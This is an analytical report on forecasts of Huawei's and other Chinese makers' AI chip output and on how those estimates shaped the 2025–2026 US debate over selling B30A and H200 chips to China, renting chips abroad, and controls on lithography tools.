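Later forecasts use different units and measure China against different baselines, so their percentages can't be compared without adjustment. Epoch AI measures output in H100-equivalents. The H100 is an older Nvidia chip, and about 3.8 H100s equal one B300 when measured by TPP.

| Forecast for 2026 | What it measures | Amount | Share and base |
|---|---|---|---|
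| IFP, October 2025 | Huawei's computing power | 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents | 1 to 2% of US production |
| Council on Foreign Relations, December 2025, median case | Huawei's computing power | One million chips | About 2% of Nvidia's |
| DIGITIMES, April 2026 | Shipments by all Chinese makers | 2.12 million chips | About 13% of the world market |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Huawei's computing power | 880,000 H100-equivalents | Under 4% of Nvidia's |
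| Epoch AI, Chinese HBM only | Huawei's computing power | About 120,000 H100-equivalents | About 0.5% of Nvidia's |

The Council's 2% is half the share in its high case, which assumes twice as many chips. We converted the last amount in the table from Epoch AI's 240,000 chips.

Epoch AI's main forecast for Huawei is about 230,000 B300-equivalents, more than 40% above the top of IFP's range. Its estimate of Huawei's output as a percentage of American output is closer to IFP's, because Epoch AI also expects Nvidia to produce much more, about 23 million H100-equivalents. If Nvidia makes 63% of American computing power, as in IFP's model, Huawei's output is about 2.4% of the American total. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty, Huawei would reach only 6% of Nvidia's output. IFP seems to have underestimated Huawei's shipments considerably, but only slightly underestimated them as a percentage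 of American output.

Epoch AI's agreement with IFP is not fully independent evidence. Both based their memory forecasts on SemiAnalysis figures, and Epoch AI thanks Saif Khan, who co-wrote IFP's October report, for comments.

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about a million H100-equivalents in 2028 if it uses only Chinese HBM, still about 1% of Nvidia's output. Memory would explain less of the gap by then. Nvidia would have 11 times as much usable HBM as Huawei, down from 73 times in 2026, but it would get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte, up from almost three times.

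Huawei has since sped up its plans. Its new roadmap aims for a sevenfold improvement in performance over two generations of chips, partly by redesigning them for less precise arithmetic, which lets the same silicon do more calculations. Somala and Bye (2026) take this roadmap into account in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* and still expect Huawei to remain around four years behind Nvidia until 2030.

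IFP assumed that the output of Huawei's Chinese rivals is half of Huawei's, but newer evidence suggests that this may be too high. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts all the domestic AI chips that China has acquired so far. Huawei's chips come to about 701,000 H100-equivalents and its rivals' to about 203,000, or 29% as much. However, some of the rivals' figures stop in mid-2025, and a total built up over several years can't establish the ratio for 2026.

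### Huawei's sales and market share

Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Epoch AI cites. That matches Epoch AI's own estimate. Shipments would nearly double from 2025, but their total computing power would grow more slowly because most of the new chips are 950s, each with about two-thirds of a 910C's TPP.

Counting chips rather than computing power also makes China look stronger in international comparisons. DIGITIMES (2026) expects Chinese makers' shipments to rise by 136% and their share of the world market to reach about 13%. Their share of the world's new computing power would be much smaller, because the average Nvidia chip is several times as fast as the average Chinese one.

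TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) puts domestic chips on track for nearly 90% of China's high-end market in 2026. This share depends on imports as well as Chinese production. If Chinese and foreign companies each sell 100 chips in China, and foreign sales then fall to 11, the domestic share rises from 50% to 90%, even though Chinese factories have made no more chips and Chinese buyers have obtained far fewer. TrendForce considered deliveries of Nvidia's H200 to China highly uncertain, so falling imports may have raised the domestic share in this way.

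Revenue has a similar weakness because it reflects prices. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's 950DT costs about $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 about $40,000. At those prices, a dollar spent on the B300 buys about 3.4 times as much peak 4-bit computing power. If a shortage let Huawei raise its prices, its revenue could grow without it supplying more computing power.

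## How the estimate was used in the dispute over export controls

IFP used its production estimate mainly to calculate the compute advantage, which is the ratio of the new computing power American buyers obtain to the new computing power Chinese buyers obtain. Chinese buyers get only part of theirs from chips made in China, so an error in the estimate changes the ratio a great deal in some of IFP's scenarios and hardly at all in others.

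### The B30A scenarios

Adamson and colleagues assume that buyers in the United States get 75% of the American chips that don't go to China, and that buyers in partner countries get the other 25%. With no exports and no smuggling, China has only the 167,000 B300-equivalents it makes itself in 2026:

compute advantage = (75% of 6.89 million) ÷ 167,000 = 31

Every other scenario adds the American chips that reach China to the 167,000. Smuggling alone lowers the advantage to 11.7. The assumed smuggling rate, 4% of US production, comes from an estimate by CNAS, another Washington think tank, that smugglers took 140,000 chips to China in 2024. If those were all H100s, they were equivalent to about 37,000 B300s, out of the 923,000 B300-equivalents that American firms produced that year.

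Legal sales would add far more. In the conservative case, China buys 26% of the chips Nvidia had planned to make, matching China's share of Nvidia's revenue before the 2022 controls. That is 1.13 million B300-equivalents, and the advantage falls to 4.0. The baseline case raises the share to 45%, modeled on how Chinese firms stockpiled chipmaking tools in 2024. In the aggressive case, Google, Amazon and the other American chip designers also sell to China.

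The results also depend on whether factories can make extra chips for China. If they can't, each chip sold to China is one fewer for everyone else, which also reduces the American side of the ratio.

| Scenario for 2026 | B300-equivalents reaching China | Advantage if supply expands | Advantage if supply is fixed | Advantage if supply expands and China makes twice as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No exports or smuggling | 0 | 31 | 31 | 15 |
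| Smuggling only | 276,000 | 11.7 | 11.2 | 8.5 |
| Conservative B30A sales | 1.13 million | 4.0 | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| Baseline B30A sales | 1.95 million | 2.4 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Aggressive sales by all US designers | 3.10 million | 1.6 | China ahead by 1.1 | 1.5 |

IFP did not publish the figures for doubled Chinese output, but they follow from its formula. (In the aggressive case with expanding supply, IFP's text says China buys 31% of planned production. The published result of 1.6 requires 45%. The 31% is China's share of the enlarged total.)

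If China makes twice as much as IFP expects, the American advantage without exports halves, from 31 to about 15. With conservative B30A sales, it falls only from 4.0 to 3.5, because domestic chips are only about an eighth of China's supply in that scenario. So IFP's conclusion that B30A sales would shrink the American lead doesn't depend on an accurate production estimate. Without any American chips, China would have to make nearly eight times as much as IFP forecast to reduce the advantage to 4, and no forecast for 2026 is close to that high.

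The size of the drop is more open to question. IFP's summary compares an advantage of 31 with one of less than 4, a drop of about seven-eighths, but the 31 assumes that the United States stops smuggling completely. If smuggling would otherwise continue at the assumed rate, conservative sales reduce the advantage from 11.7 to 4.0, a drop of about two-thirds.

All these ratios also describe only a single year's new chips. Adamson and colleagues cite an estimate that the American lead in AI supercomputers already running was about fivefold in 2025. A year at 31 to 1 would widen that lead, but 31 to 1 is not the ratio of the two countries' total computing power.

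In November 2025 the Trump administration decided not to let Nvidia sell a Blackwell chip to China. IFP had argued for that outcome, but it does not claim to have influenced the decision.

### The H200 and the January 2026 rule

A month later, the dispute was about the H200. The Institute for Progress kept its production figures but replaced its single figure of a 31-fold advantage with a range of 21 to 49. The range comes entirely from the choice of number format, not from uncertainty about Chinese output.

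Measured at 8 bits, China's output counts for 50% more, which lowers the ratio of American to Chinese computing power from 31 to about 21. If American companies can fully use 4-bit arithmetic, each B300 does three times as many operations, while Huawei's chips gain nothing. IFP assumes that 70% of American computing power would benefit. This includes all of Nvidia's 63% share and about half of Google's 13%, because Google's chips can use 4-bit numbers to run models but not to train them. The American total is then multiplied by 2.4 (0.7 × 3 + 0.3), which raises the ratio to about 49.

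The report's figures for the advantage after unrestricted H200 sales don't quite agree with one another. The summary gives 6.7 to 1.2. The body gives 4.0 to 1.3 and then 6.7 to 2.1, and attributes both of these ranges to heavy use of 4-bit arithmetic. The sentence about the lower range is almost certainly missing a "not", since IFP introduces the higher one with "however" and explains it by 4-bit use. The summary seems to have merged the two, with a small discrepancy at the bottom:

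| Arithmetic that US companies use | No exports or smuggling | Unrestricted H200 sales |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 21 | 4.0 to 1.3 |
| 4-bit where possible | 49 | 6.7 to 2.1 |

These results are slightly better for the United States than the B30A ones because the H200 is worse value. IFP calculates that a Chinese lab using H200s would pay about 50% more to match an American training cluster, compared with 20% more using B30As. It assumes that China would spend the same amount and get 70% as much computing power.

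President Trump announced in December that he would allow H200 sales to China, against IFP's advice. In January 2026, the Commerce Department issued a rule that lets officials approve licences case by case for chips up to the level of the H200 and AMD's MI325X. Exports of each chip to China can't exceed half the volume shipped for use in the United States, and sellers must certify that they aren't delaying American orders or diverting factory capacity from American customers.

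That cap made the unrestricted scenarios much less relevant. IFP estimated that about 2.1 million H200s had been sold worldwide, three-quarters of them for use in the United States, so Nvidia could export about 787,500. AMD could add about 29,600 chips, for a total of roughly 817,000. IFP rounded this up to a limit of one million in case the sales data were incomplete. A million H200s equal about 263,000 B300-equivalents, close to what IFP assumed smugglers would bring in. Those H200s would lower the advantage from 31 to about 12, measured by total processing performance (TPP).

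IFP shows no working for its claim that a million chips would give China about four times what it could make that year. The note attached to the claim refers readers to the December report, whose text gives China's 2026 output only as 1 to 2% of American production. The multiple depends on which estimate of Chinese output goes underneath:

| Estimate of 2026 output | B300-equivalents | A million H200s as a multiple |
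|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis, Huawei only | 62,000 | 4.2 |
| 1% of US production | 69,000 | 3.8 |
| Bloomberg, Huawei only | 160,000 | 1.6 |
| IFP in October, all Chinese makers | 167,000 | 1.6 |
| Epoch AI, Huawei only | 230,000 | 1.1 |

The claim fits either the SemiAnalysis forecast or the bottom of IFP's own percentage range. But even under the highest estimate in the table, a million H200s would more than double the computing power available from Chinese production.

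The March report mainly argues that making H200s for China would leave fewer chips for American customers, an argument that doesn't depend on Chinese production. An H200 uses six stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and Nvidia's newer B200 uses eight of the same kind. If memory is the limit, American customers lose three-quarters of a B200 for each H200 made for China, or 1.7 times the H200's 8-bit performance. IFP calls this a maximum because it assumes that memory makers can't expand supply. It also applies only to newly made chips. For the 700,000 H200s that Nvidia reportedly already had in stock, IFP found only weak public evidence that American customers would lose out.

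### Whether American chips replace Chinese ones

Supporters of chip sales to China argue that each customer who buys from Nvidia is one Huawei loses. They say a smaller market would make it harder for Huawei to grow and compete abroad, and would delay China's self-sufficiency. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, called giving up the Chinese market "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

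Adamson and colleagues reply that Huawei can't make enough chips to meet demand, so it would sell everything it made even if Nvidia returned. They also argue that Beijing would protect Huawei's sales anyway, for example by keeping American chips out of critical infrastructure, as it did with Micron's memory chips in 2023. If they are right on both points, American chips would add to China's supply without replacing any of Huawei's.

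IFP's arithmetic on B30A sales in 2026 is hard to dispute. Even if the sales caused every Chinese AI chipmaker to stop production, China would lose 167,000 B300-equivalents and gain 1.13 million, and the American advantage would be 4.6 instead of 4.0. The case is less clear for a million H200s. If they replaced all domestic production, China would gain only about 96,000 B300-equivalents on net, based on IFP's October figures.

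But supporters of sales mostly make a claim about later years, which a forecast for one year can't settle. Revenue that Huawei earns in 2026 can pay for factories that open in 2028. The claim that supply limits Huawei is also weaker than it was in October 2025, because the Ascend 950PR probably needs no HBM. If Huawei can use its surplus of dies in such chips, its output may depend more on how many customers it has.

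A complete sales ban could also help Huawei if it led Beijing to give the company's chips to expert developers such as DeepSeek, who would improve the software that runs on them. The Institute for Progress (IFP) accepts in a note to its December report that this might happen, but replies that it is happening anyway. DeepSeek owned Nvidia chips, but Beijing had already made it work with Huawei, and it failed to complete a training run as a result. IFP adds that better software won't help much if Huawei can't make more chips. This reply, too, depends on the production forecast and on strict controls on chipmaking tools.

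### What happened to the H200s

IFP expected Chinese companies to want American chips and Beijing to allow the imports before long. By October 2025, Chinese regulators had recently banned purchases of two weaker Nvidia chips, the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D. Adamson and colleagues predicted that such restrictions would be "short-lived or reduced in scope" if Beijing wanted to avoid falling further behind. They thought Beijing might be bargaining for a better chip, or might relax the ban once Huawei had sold out of chips.

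They were right about the companies. By January 2026 Chinese buyers had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s, twice IFP's estimate of what the rule would allow. Beijing, however, let very few in:

- **July 2026:** The US commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, as Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, reported.
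- **August:** Beijing began to approve imports case by case. Each company's American licence reportedly covered up to 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.
- **November:** Nvidia said it had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products in the quarter ending 25 October but was no longer shipping any. It did not say why, or for how long. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) adds that several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, while some 600,000 sat in Hong Kong because Beijing withheld approval.

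At the reported price of about $27,000 a chip, $2.4 billion would buy roughly 89,000 H200s, equivalent to 23,000 B300s. That would lower IFP's no-exports advantage only from 31 times to about 27 times. The chips waiting in Hong Kong were equivalent to about 158,000 B300s, nearly as much as IFP expected all Chinese makers to produce in 2026.

More than a year after IFP's prediction, Beijing was still restricting imports and had extended the restrictions to a chip that no Chinese company could match. IFP had also expected Beijing to guarantee demand for domestic chips, which proved more accurate than IFP seems to have thought. Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown researcher whom Technopolis News cites, thinks Beijing puts demand for Chinese chips ahead of access to Nvidia's better ones.

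If Beijing was willing to go without so much computing power, it presumably believed that imports would hurt Chinese chipmakers, as supporters of sales had said. That lends their argument some support, but too few H200s arrived to show whether sales would have slowed Huawei down.

Chinese companies can also rent American chips in data centres abroad, which IFP's scenarios leave out. IFP counts chips by who buys them, so a chip that a Malaysian company buys and rents to a Chinese lab counts towards the total for America's partners. If Chinese customers rented a tenth of the partners' chips in 2026, they would gain about 172,000 B300-equivalents, slightly more than IFP's estimate of China's entire output.

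There are signs that such renting is common. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese AI model shows signs of training on banned Blackwell chips, and the export lawyer Dan Fisher-Owens says the training may have happened outside China. On 16 November 2026 the United States issued rules that bar advanced American chips from foreign data centres serving Chinese customers remotely. The investment bank Jefferies expects the rules to cost Nvidia $44 to 62 billion in data-centre revenue the following year. At about $40,000 each, $44 billion would buy 1.1 million B300s. Some of that revenue comes from other equipment and customers, but rented chips could still easily exceed what China makes. A 31-fold compute advantage therefore holds only if smuggling stops and Chinese companies rent almost no chips abroad.

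### Restricting tools and memory

IFP proposes stopping China from expanding its own chip production as an alternative to selling it chips. Adamson and colleagues recommend barring all sales of immersion DUV machines to China, as does the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. They would also tighten controls on the tools that etch, deposit and inspect the layers of a chip. They want HBM sellers to check their customers more carefully, so that the memory goes only to known companies with a legitimate use for it.

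Checks on HBM buyers could reduce smuggling, but they wouldn't affect memory that Huawei has already stored or that CXMT makes. A ban on new lithography machines would work slowly, because China already has several hundred. *Lithography War* (@lithos_graphein, 2026), a pseudonymous commentary, estimates that about 350 are in operation. Chinese output in the next year or two depends more on whether ASML keeps servicing those machines.

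The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, would push the Netherlands, Japan and other allies to align their controls on chipmaking tools with American ones. Allies would have 150 days to do so, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access*. If they refused, the United States could apply its own controls to their machines. The bill would block sales of immersion machines to China, and the Senate version would also cut off servicing for those already there.

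The Dutch government opposes the bill because it thinks each country should decide its own export controls, and members of the Dutch parliament have backed the government. China accounts for about a fifth of ASML's sales this year, according to *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026) from the Chinese technology site 快科技. Up to $9 billion in sales is at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026).

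ASML also argues that a ban would backfire by speeding up the development of Chinese machines. Adamson and colleagues cite an analyst who thinks China is unlikely to gain meaningful capability in immersion lithography within ten years. If that is right, a ban would limit Chinese chipmaking for a long time, and ASML's warning would matter less. @lithos_graphein describes a different assumption in Washington, that China will soon have its own machines and the United States must act while it still can. If so, a ban would delay Chinese chipmaking for less time, and it would give Chinese toolmakers a protected market just as their products became usable.

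Senators have attached the MATCH Act to the annual defence bill. In late November 2026 Congress was still negotiating the text.
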